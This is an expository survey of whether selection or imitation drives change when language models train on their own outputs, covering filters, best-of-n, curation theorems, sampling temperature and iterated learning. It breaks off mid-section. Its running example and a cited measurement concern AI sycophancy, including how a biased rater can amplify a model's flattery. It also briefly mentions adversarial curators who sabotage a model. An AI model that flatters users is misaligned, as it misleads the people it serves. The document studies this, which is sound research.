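# Selection and imitation as causes of change when language models train on their own outputs

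## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-generated training means training a language model on text that it or an earlier version of it produced. Developers do this because good human-written text is scarce and expensive, whereas a model can keep generating new solutions to the same problems. It also happens unintentionally. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that model-written text is spreading across the web, and that future models will train on scrapes of it. Sometimes developers filter, rank or reward the outputs before training on them, and sometimes the model learns to imitate them all. In either case, the trained model may behave differently from the original, and it is not obvious which part of the procedure caused the change.

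### Probabilities, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

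p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Text with a high probability is typical of what the model learned from, but it is not necessarily correct. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats this distinction as basic.

A program produces a reply by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. It usually adjusts the probabilities first, according to its sampling settings. One of these is the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, 0.7 lowers the rarer token's probability to about 4%, and 1.5 raises it to about 19%.

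The other adjustment, truncation, bars unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from its raw probabilities. They blamed the tail, the tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together come up too often. In the two-token example, setting p to 0.8 removes the rarer token completely, because the more common one already has a probability of 90%.

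Such settings are common. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, list the officially recommended ones for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba: a temperature of 0.7, then top-k of 20, then top-p of 0.8. So in practice, a model usually produces already likely text more often than its own probabilities would imply.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of texts. It usually minimizes the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token, summed over each text and averaged over the set. Each training step takes a batch of texts and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to make the tokens in the batch a little more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to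 one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. The model represents similar contexts in similar ways, so a change learned in one context carries over to others that the training set never contained.

There is a more compact way to put this. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 10% and 90% while Q gives them 5% and 95%, the divergence from P to Q is about 0.021, and from Q to P it is about 0.017. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training texts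 to that of the model. Fine-tuning therefore pulls a model towards the make-up of its training set, however that make-up came about.

### The loop

When the training set comes from the model, the procedure closes into a loop. One pass through it is a round.

1. Sample. Collect prompts and have the model write one or more outputs for each.
2. Select, or do not. Either keep every output on equal terms, or give some more weight than others because of what they contain.
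3. Train the model on the result.
4. Repeat, with the new model as the writer.

In plain imitation, the model trains on all of its own outputs with the usual next-token loss, and each output counts equally. Selection is any step that gives some outputs more weight in training because of their content, whether by a filter, a ranking or a reward. The methods used in later experiments differ mainly in how they select outputs.

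| Method | What happens at the selection step |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Nothing; every output enters training with equal weight |
| Rejection sampling | A check throws out the outputs that fail, and training uses the rest |
| STaR | An answer key keeps solutions that end in the right answer; after a miss, the model tries again with the answer as a hint |
| Expert iteration | A slower procedure, such as a search, finds better outputs than the model would usually write, and the model imitates those |
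| Self-rewarding | The model scores its own outputs, and training favours the best over the worst |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward sets how strongly, and sometimes in which direction, training moves each output's probability |

The rows have more in common than their names suggest. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe a family of these methods with a single formula. If each output y has a non-negative weight w(x, y), then the distribution that training aims at is

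target(y | x) ∝ w(x, y) × p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability with which the model produced y in the first place. A filter sets w to 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for those that fail. Plain imitation sets w to 1 for everything, and Huang and colleagues accordingly treat it as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response. Reinforcement learning in general is looser, since its rewards can be negative and then push an output's probability down. But the formula makes plain what selection can and cannot do within one round. It reweights what the model wrote. An output that never appeared in the sample has no weight to raise.

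The verifier, which supplies the weights, can be anything that judges an output. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of judging by correct final answers, adherence to safety principles, a majority vote among many samples, or the model's own verdict. Selection can also apply to parts of an output. The method in *ROSS* (2026) trains only on the useful portions of a successful attempt.

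Researchers do not always use these labels strictly. Expert iteration began with board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used a tree search to find strong moves in the game of Hex and trained a neural network to imitate the search. The improved network then guided the search. People who work on language models now use the name more loosely. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on turning program specifications into formal ones, "expert iteration" means three rounds in which a model drafts an output, repairs it over several attempts, and later trains on the runs that meet the acceptance criteria (4,960 of 12,225). "Unfiltered" can be loose as well. Zhang and colleagues do not check responses for correctness, but they do drop empty responses and one-line stubs, which is strictly speaking a small amount of selection.

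### Restarting and continuing

Most loops sample text from the latest model, but they differ in which model they then train. Some fine-tune the original model afresh each round on the newest text, while others train the latest model further.

Roe and colleagues ran both restarted and continuing loops. In their supervised fine-tuning, which uses standard next-token training, every round starts again from the initial model, so only the text carries changes forward. In their main experiments with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of replies with one to prefer and one to avoid, each round continues from the model the last one produced. Earlier changes to the parameters therefore persist unless later training undoes them. This could matter a good deal for slow changes, because small shifts in the parameters can accumulate when they aren't reset each round.

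*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) restarts from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, that is, learning the quirks of a small training set. Singh and colleagues restart too, partly to protect performance on tasks outside the training set. Anthony and colleagues train a new network each round, and in a second version they pool the data from all rounds so far, so old outputs still affect what the new network learns. By contrast, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts each preference-training round from the model that the previous round produced. So does the filtered loop in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which samples four attempts at each training task, keeps those that pass every check, and trains the model further on them.

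Reinforcement learning usually collects new outputs more often than the other methods do. In its standard form, it repeatedly updates the model and samples from the updated version, so the data stay on-policy, meaning they come from the model as it is at that point in training. The other methods typically generate a large batch with a fixed model and then train on it. This takes less compute, but by the last training step the text comes from an earlier version of the model.

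### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition, or trait, is how often a model shows a given behaviour over a stated range of prompts. The range is part of the definition because the rate can vary widely between kinds of prompt. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in conversations where people had asked the company's model, Claude, what they should do in their personal lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, 38% of those about spirituality, and 18% of those where users pushed back against Claude's first answer. The model therefore has no single rate of sycophancy. A rate also depends on the sampling settings and on who or what judges the outputs, so testing whether a training loop changes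 a disposition requires keeping the range of prompts, the sampling settings and the judge the same between rounds.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity (their word for disposition), which is what it tends to do. They fit a statistical model to a system's answers to place it on a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity. A plain rate is cruder, but anyone can count it and follow it from round to round. Some experiments don't report a rate. Roe and colleagues, for example, have another model score each reply from 1 to 100 for a trait. The average score can rise because more replies show the trait or because the replies that show it do so more strongly.

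For tasks with right answers, the common yardstick is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of the n include at least one of them:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

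where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three of their example problems show why k matters. Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With one attempt the last looks hopeless. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 39%. Sampling settings come into it too: for one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since many attempts help only if they differ.

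Pass@1 is therefore a kind of disposition, the rate at which a model answers correctly in one attempt. Pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of capability, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it this way, with k up to 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the two together. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k doesn't change, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce. If the model can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before in the same number of attempts, its capability has grown. The test is imperfect, because any finite k will miss some very rare successes, but it distinguishes these two changes, which an accuracy score alone does not.

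### A model that flatters in one reply out of ten

To see how one round of training affects how often a model flatters the user, suppose it does so in 10% of its replies to a fixed range of prompts, such as requests for comments on a piece of writing. The model is able both to flatter and to refrain, so the 10% reflects only its disposition. A developer samples one reply to each of 1,000 such prompts, and about 100 of the replies flatter the user.

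Under plain imitation, all 1,000 replies go into the training set, so flattery appears there about as often as the model produces it. If a rater who enjoys praise keeps all 100 flattering replies and only half of the other 900, flattery makes up 100 of the 550 replies kept, or about 18%. That share falls to about 5%, or 50 of 950, with a stricter rater who keeps every plain reply and half of the flattering ones.

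These percentages describe the training set, and the new model need not match them. Training may move the model only part of the way toward them. The sample might by chance have contained 85 flattering replies, or 115. If the developer sampled at a lower temperature than the one used to measure the 10%, that may have reduced the flattery before any rater saw the replies. Training on comments about poems may also change how the model comments on business plans.

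There are three views of what matters most when a model trains on its own outputs. The first is that selection sets the direction of change, because unfiltered text pulls a model towards what it already does, and a steady move away from 10% therefore requires a verifier that, on average, judges flattering and plain replies differently. The second is that imitation alone changes models, because the sampled text never exactly matches the model's probabilities and the trained model never exactly matches the text. The third, from population genetics, is that both processes act at once and that an experimenter can measure the size of each and compare them.

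## The case that selection drives the change

On the selection view, the model that flatters the user in 10% of its replies should still do so in about 10% after training on all of them, because unfiltered samples don't systematically push the rate up or down. The argument for this is mostly mathematical.

### Why unfiltered samples cancel out

Training follows a gradient, a list of numbers that tells how fast some quantity would change if each parameter rose slightly. In plain imitation, the quantity is the log-probability of the sampled output. Write p(y) for the probability that the current model gives to output y, leaving out the prompt. By the usual rule for logarithms, the gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so a rare output can have a large effect when it does appear. But the model also produces output y with probability p(y), and in the average over samples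 the two factors cancel:

average of ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose that one parameter, the log-odds of flattery, controls how often the flattering model flatters, and that the current rate is 10%. A flattering reply in the training set pushes this parameter up by 0.9 (one minus the probability of flattery), and a plain reply pushes it down by 0.1. Flattering replies push nine times as hard, but plain ones are nine times as common, so the average push is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

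Huang and colleagues apply the identity to whole training runs. They consider a loop that samples a small batch from the current model, takes one step of plain gradient descent, and samples again from the updated model. They show in a lemma that the parameters form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The parameters move because every batch is a finite sample, but the average move is zero at every step.

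The lemma is only approximate for probabilities, because a probability is a curved function of the parameters. The error shrinks with the square of the step size. In the one-parameter example, a step of size 0.1 on a single reply takes the expected rate of flattery from 10% to about 10.003%, and averaging over a larger batch makes the error even smaller.

The same identity explains why plain imitation amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every output. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, which multiplies each output's log-probability gradient by its reward before averaging. If every reward is 1, the multiplication has no effect and the update is plain imitation. The average is zero, as it is for any constant reward. Huang and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on sampling. They look for the distribution with the highest expected reward,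 minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. When the reward is constant, the best distribution is the current model, because moving away incurs the penalty without raising the expected reward.

The identity depends on three conditions, which *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out in its own proof. The outputs must be sampled from the same model that is being trained, with its probabilities unaltered. The loss must cover the whole output, including the token that ends it. Every output must also count equally. In the paper's two-answer example, dividing each answer's loss by its length makes the identity fail, and training then favours the shorter answer. The main dispute with the imitation view is whether real training meets these conditions.

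The identity strictly covers only the first step after sampling, but many loops take thousands of steps on one large batch and need a slightly different argument. With a very large unfiltered batch, the training texts have the same distribution as the model's outputs, so the next-token loss starts at its minimum and training can't lower it further. With a smaller batch, the minimum shifts by chance and the outputs can also become less varied, but the expected share of flattery in the batch is still 10%.

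### What a filter adds

Selection gives each output a weight w(y). If the model then learns the reweighted distribution exactly, its new probabilities are

p′(y) = p(y) × w(y) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight over the model's outputs. Outputs with an above-average weight become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing. A filter that passes 6% of flattering replies and 4% of the others therefore has the same effect as one that passes 60% and 40%, though it needs ten times as many samples to fill a training set.

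The case where the weight is itself the reward r is especially simple. The new mean reward is then the old average of r² divided by the old average of r. Since the average of r² equals the squared mean plus the variance,

new mean reward = old mean + variance / old mean.

With non-negative rewards the mean can never fall, and it stays the same only when the variance is zero, which means that every output the model produces earns the same reward. How good the outputs are makes no difference to this. A model that always fails and a model that always succeeds are equally beyond the reach of selection. (For traits other than the reward, a covariance takes the place of the variance, a result that biologists know as part of the Price equation.)

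Suppose a filter passes 60% of flattering replies and 40% of plain ones. If 100 of 1,000 replies are flattering, then 60 flattering and 360 plain replies pass, so flattery rises from 10% of the replies to 14.3% (60 of 420). The variance rule gives the same result. The mean pass rate starts at 0.42 and the variance of pass rates across replies is 0.0036, so the new mean is 0.42 + 0.0036/0.42 = 0.4286, which is the pass rate of a model that flatters 14.3% of the time.

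The next round starts from 14.3%, so the effect compounds. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery (the number of flattering replies per plain one) by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After six rounds the rate is about 56%. The table compares this filter with some others, all starting from 10%.

| Pass rates, flattering and plain | Odds multiply by | After 1 round | After 6 rounds | Rounds to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
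| 50% and 50% | 1 | 10% | 10% | never |
| 51% and 49% | 1.04 | 10.4% | 12.4% | 55 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 6 |
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 50% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.67 | 6.9% | 1.0% | never |

A filter that passes 51% of flattering responses and 49% of others would look random to anyone who inspected its decisions, but it would eventually make most responses flattering. After a three-round experiment, the rate of flattery would be only 11.1%, which is easy to mistake for noise. The table assumes that the model fully learns each filtered set. If it learns each set only partly, the rate changes more slowly but in the same direction.

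An experimenter could test this by running an unfiltered loop many times from the same starting model. If the selection view is right, the final rates will scatter around 10% with no common direction, while filtered runs will all move the same way, with the odds growing by roughly the same factor each round. If the unfiltered runs also all moved the same way, that would be strong evidence against the strong form of the view.

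### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

Filtered imitation, which discards bad outputs and trains the model to imitate the rest, is very close to reinforcement learning, even though no reward appears in its loss. If each passing output earns a reward of 1 and each failing output 0, the expected reward on a prompt is its pass rate, ρ. Failing outputs add nothing to the policy gradient, because their gradients are multiplied by zero, and filtered imitation leaves them out altogether. Both procedures therefore add up the same terms, but the policy gradient divides the sum by the number of all outputs, while filtered imitation divides it by the number of passing ones. On any one prompt, the expected gradient of filtered imitation is thus the policy gradient divided by ρ, which Huang and colleagues identify as the gradient of log ρ.

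Dividing by the pass rate ρ changes only how much weight prompts get relative to each other. If every prompt counts equally in training, the division multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 5% pass rate by 20 and that of a prompt with a 50% pass rate by 2, so hard prompts get more emphasis than in standard reinforcement learning. If the developer instead draws the same number of samples for each prompt and pools everything that passes, this difference disappears.

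The match between filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is exact only while the model being trained is still the one that wrote the outputs. After that, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. One such bound follows from the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z, where z is the probability of an output under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If r is the output's reward, the new model's expected reward is the average of r × z over the old model's outputs. Replacing z with 1 + log z gives a lower bound on that average, and this bound is, apart from a constant, the objective of filtered next-token training. The two are equal when z is 1, and the gap grows as z moves away from 1. When z is 10, for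 example, 1 + log z is only 3.3. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, which improves the trained model.

This also explains why such loops need repeated rounds of sampling. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on more stable reinforcement learning for language models, notes that without negative examples the training objective keeps a model close to the distribution that produced its data. Progress then stalls until somebody samples again from the updated model. In the flattery example, training on the first large filtered batch gets the model to 14.3% and no further, however long it continues. Reaching 20% requires a new batch from the new model.

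Because plain imitation's gradient is zero on average, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the expected update. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same expected update as rewards of +½ and −½, although the second scheme can be less noisy. Only differences between rewards affect the average, and in plain imitation there are none. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, find an implicit reward structure in the gradients of ordinary fine-tuning too, but a model that trains on other people's text has not sampled it from its own probabilities, so the gradients are not guaranteed to cancel.

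Developers can also rank outputs instead of passing or failing them. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n outputs for a prompt and a scorer keeps the highest-ranked one. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on outputs chosen in this way, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note. They prove a limit on how far one such round can move a model. The KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the original one is at most

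log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. This comes to about 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it takes many more samples to go a little further.

Beirami and colleagues refute earlier papers' treatment of the formula as the exact divergence, using a model with two equally likely outputs. The worse output is selected only if all n samples are that output, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice, which is common with long texts. For a coarse trait such as flattery, it is better to compute the effect directly. A scorer that always prefers flattery would raise the rate of flattery from 10% to 34% with four samples per prompt and to 81% with sixteen.

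### Curation over many rounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about what happens when people keep choosing their favourite outputs and developers keep training on them. The setting comes from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request and lets the user enlarge one. The enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset. In the general version, the model generates K outputs and a person picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much the person likes it. The next model trains only on the picks.

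They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r).

This closely resembles the variance rule, but it divides by the highest value instead of the mean, which makes the result a lower bound. The factor (K − 1)/K accounts for the limited choice. If K is 1, people have nothing to choose between, so the guaranteed rise is zero.

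Over many rounds, the average value converges to the highest value the original model can produce, and the variance falls to zero. If the original model produces top-valued outputs with some positive probability, the final model produces only those, in the same relative proportions as before. For very large K, curation also corresponds exactly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the generator to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The distribution after t rounds of curation is the one this method aims for when the penalty has strength 1/t. People who share the pictures they like are therefore in effect training the next generator by reinforcement learning, even if no one intends it.

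The proof assumes that each new model learns the curated distribution perfectly, with no imitation error. It therefore shows that selection alone can produce a directed change, but not how large imitation errors are in practice.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop with real training, using an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used simulated choices to keep 2,500. When the simulated chooser preferred images classified as aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds. In a second experiment, the chooser preferred images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The class proportions became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

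Including real data in the training mix limits this process. For a loop without curation, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model returns to its best fit to the real data if it starts close enough, can fit the data well, and trains on a mix in which the share of model-made data isn't too large. With curation, the model settles elsewhere, and the average of e^r stays above its level in the real data however long the loop runs. But if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, the model's KL divergence from the real data stays below a fixed bound. In the experiment that favoured confident classifications, a training mix with two-thirds real images kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

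The same thing happens in the flattery example if replies from the original model serve as the real data. If they make up half of every training set and the other half comes through the 60/40 filter, the rate of flattery settles at about 16% instead of climbing towards 100%. If they make up only a tenth, it settles at about 74%. A modest share of fixed data therefore limits the change, but the rate may still settle far from where it started.

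The theorem also assumes that all the curators want the same thing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a second group of curators who choose by a different reward, for instance because a competitor has hired them to sabotage the model. The change in the ordinary users' average reward then depends on the variance of their own reward and its covariance with the second group's reward. If the covariance is positive, the average still rises to its maximum. If it is negative, the average may fluctuate or fall, and adding real data is not a sufficient defence. In the flattery example, suppose 30% of the raters prefer plain replies as strongly as the others prefer flattery. The combined pass rates become 54% for flattering replies and 46% for plain ones, and after six rounds the rate of flattery is 22.5% instead of 56%. If most of the raters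 prefer plain replies, flattery declines.

People's tastes also change with what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this by moving users' preferences a little each round towards the average features of the model's outputs. If training uses only curated outputs, the system has one possible end point for each kind of output, and a kind with a large enough initial lead in both the model and users' preferences takes over completely. If training also includes enough real data, the system reaches the same end point from any start.

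In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, on CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes in the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats shifted the output towards cats. When 90% of each training set was real images, the output stayed close to an even mix in both cases. They also steered the outcome by choosing which real images to include. In one run, two-thirds of the training data was model-made and the users initially preferred aeroplanes, but the chosen real images kept frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% of the output.

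These results are better evidence for selection than for the feedback between users and model. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs per round, so after 20 rounds they still mostly reflected the starting preference. The proof also does not cover the stable runs. When choices are as sharp as those in the experiment, its condition allows less than one part in ten billion of the data to be model-made, but runs with 10% were stable. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants behind the condition are worst-case values.

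### How good the filter has to be

Selection can improve a model beyond its current average because judging is often easier than producing. The essayist Gwern made this argument in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (2022), in response to fears that image generators would ruin the training data of their successors. People recognise a good picture more easily than they make one, so the more heavily they filter what they share, the more the next model can learn about quality. It can also learn from posts that mock a badly drawn hand, because they label it as a mistake.

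The filter therefore seems to limit how far the model can improve. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2022) states that the quality of the filter determines the upper bound of performance. If a filter can't distinguish a very good short story from an excellent one, the model's stories improve only until the filter can't distinguish between them. The variance rule leads to the same conclusion, because once every story passes equally often, the variance of the weights is zero, even if a better critic could still rank the stories.

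Gwern disagreed in a comment under the post, writing that "the filter may not be all that important" and that it is more useful to ask where new information comes from. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero have nothing that most people would call a filter, yet they keep improving with more computing power because search and the rules of the game supply new information. In another example, OpenAI fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on French translations written by a large version. The small model improved greatly, although the samples contained very little information about French. Gwern argues that it could already translate, and that the samples resolved its uncertainty about which task the prompt called for. Gwern thinks training on the majority answer among 20 samples has a similar effect, and that both methods work only once.

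These cases weaken the selection view less than they might seem to. The result of a game is an unusually reliable verifier. A majority vote gives some answers more weight because of what they contain, which is selection in the sense used here. The French translations came from a different model, so the small model wasn't training on its own outputs. Gwern also accepts the zero-variance argument for programs that learn purely by evolution. Such a program stops learning once it beats a random opponent nearly every time, and it never starts learning against a superhuman opponent that always wins, because in both cases all its variants do equally well.

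Gwern's game example shows that the supply of outputs can limit improvement, as well as the filter. A search that finds stronger moves gives training better moves to choose from, even though the rules that decide who wins stay the same. harsimony's post also allows for this limit, because a good filter helps only if the model writes good stories often enough for the filter to find some.

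## The case that imitation alone changes a model

The zero-gradient identity holds for a model that trains on exact samples from itself, under the same prompt, by plain gradient descent. Hardly any real training runs meet all these conditions. The learner has tendencies that don't come from the data, the sampling settings alter the text, and the text may have been generated from a different prompt than the one it is paired with in training. On the imitation view, each of these can move a model steadily in one direction even if nobody filters, ranks or rewards the outputs.

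### The learner's own bias

Researchers studied a similar loop in human language before anyone ran it on language models. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's utterances and then produces the utterances from which the next person learns. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to hypothesis h about the language before hearing anything. After hearing data d, it updates this to the posterior,

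P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

It then adopts one hypothesis at random, according to these posterior probabilities, and speaks accordingly.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain converges to the prior. Suppose that speakers already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data then appear with probability P(d), and the probability that the next learner adopts h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h),

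where the sums run over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. From any other starting point the chain moves towards it, because every learner applies the prior again, while the original language directly influences only the first learner. The proof requires only that learners can sometimes pass from any hypothesis to any other.

In their example, two languages share a single word and agree on half of the objects it applies to. Each learner hears about one object, and nobody chooses among utterances. Speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives language A a probability of 60%. If the first speaker uses language B, the formulas give the first learner a 36% chance of adopting A, the second 50%, and the third 56%. If the first speaker uses A, the probability of A falls towards 60%.

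The result changes if learners adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. In the same example, about 95% of learners then end up with language A for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight bias can produce near-total dominance. This matters for language models because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, gradient descent in neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. The analogy is loose, though. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to measure language models' priors, describes neural networks as still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

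The tendency of the model that each round starts from acts as the prior. Suppose a model flattered in 30% of its replies, and a developer trained it down to 10%. The developer then runs an unfiltered loop that begins with replies from the 10% model but trains the original model in every round. If the original model's tendency carries as much weight as 50 replies and each round supplies 1,000, the expected rate moves about 5% of the remaining distance back towards 30% each round. It reaches 11% after one round and 17.7% after ten. If the loop trains the 10% model instead, the prior is already 10%, so the expected rate stays there.

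More data per round slows the return. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that lengthening the lessons slightly but steadily preserves the original language indefinitely. If the developer doubles the number of replies each round, the expected rate of flattery never reaches 12%.

Learners that aren't Bayesian can also have a pull of this kind. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a learner that fits a curve to data and then repeatedly refits to its own predictions. Each fit includes regularisation, a penalty on complicated curves. The predictions are exact, so there is no sampling noise, but every round still restricts the patterns the learner can use. In the simplest version, a fit multiplies each pattern in the curve by d/(d + c), where c is the strength of the penalty and d is larger for patterns that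 the learner fits easily. A pattern that keeps 90% of its size per round still has 35% after ten rounds, whereas one that keeps 50% has 0.1%. Mobahi and colleagues conclude that a few rounds may reduce overfitting but more may leave the curve too simple to fit the data.

The training procedure can add its own bias wherever the loop starts. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, acts the same way whatever the samples contain, so it can't cancel out. Its effect is usually tiny during fine-tuning, and with the settings Zhang and colleagues used for their main experiment, it shrinks the parameters by less than 0.1% over the whole run. The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, can matter too. If it used only the direction of each gradient and updated after every reply, it would ignore the larger size of the gradients from the rare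 flattering replies and take nine steps away from flattery for every step towards it. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones, which has a much milder version of this effect, and large batches weaken it further.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran an iterated-learning chain on two open language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. One measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, a large change compared with the variation among five repeats. Discarding a random 30% of the passages did not prevent the decline, but keeping only the 70% that a larger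 model scored highest did.

The strong form of the selection view rules out a shared direction of change across repeated unfiltered runs. But Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, so the model wasn't training on its own exact distribution. Their result therefore doesn't let us tell how much of the change came from the learner and how much from those settings.

### What sampling settings do over several rounds

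Suppose that a single token decides whether a reply flatters, and that the model learns each training set exactly. A model trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 then flatters less often than the original, and sampling from it at 0.7 lowers the rate further. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, sampling at T₁, learning the result and sampling at T₂ is the same as sampling from the original model once at T₁ × T₂. After three rounds at 0.7, the model therefore behaves like the original at a temperature of 0.34.

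| Sampling temperature | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 34.3% |

These changes happen as fast as those from a fairly strict filter, even though no one judges the replies. Truncation is more abrupt, because once a top-p of 0.8 has removed the 10% option, the next model has no examples to relearn it from.

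Li and colleagues point out that a steady push can help or harm performance on another task, depending on how well its gradient lines up with that task's gradient. To a first approximation, a small step improves performance on the other task in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, and worsens it if the product is negative.

### Imitating the answer to a different prompt

In context distillation, a developer adds an instruction or other material to the prompt, samples the model's replies, removes the addition, and trains the model to give those replies without it. Write c for the added context, x for the rest of the prompt, p₀ for the original model and p for the model in training. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss:

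loss = average of −log p(y | x), with y drawn from p₀(y | c, x).

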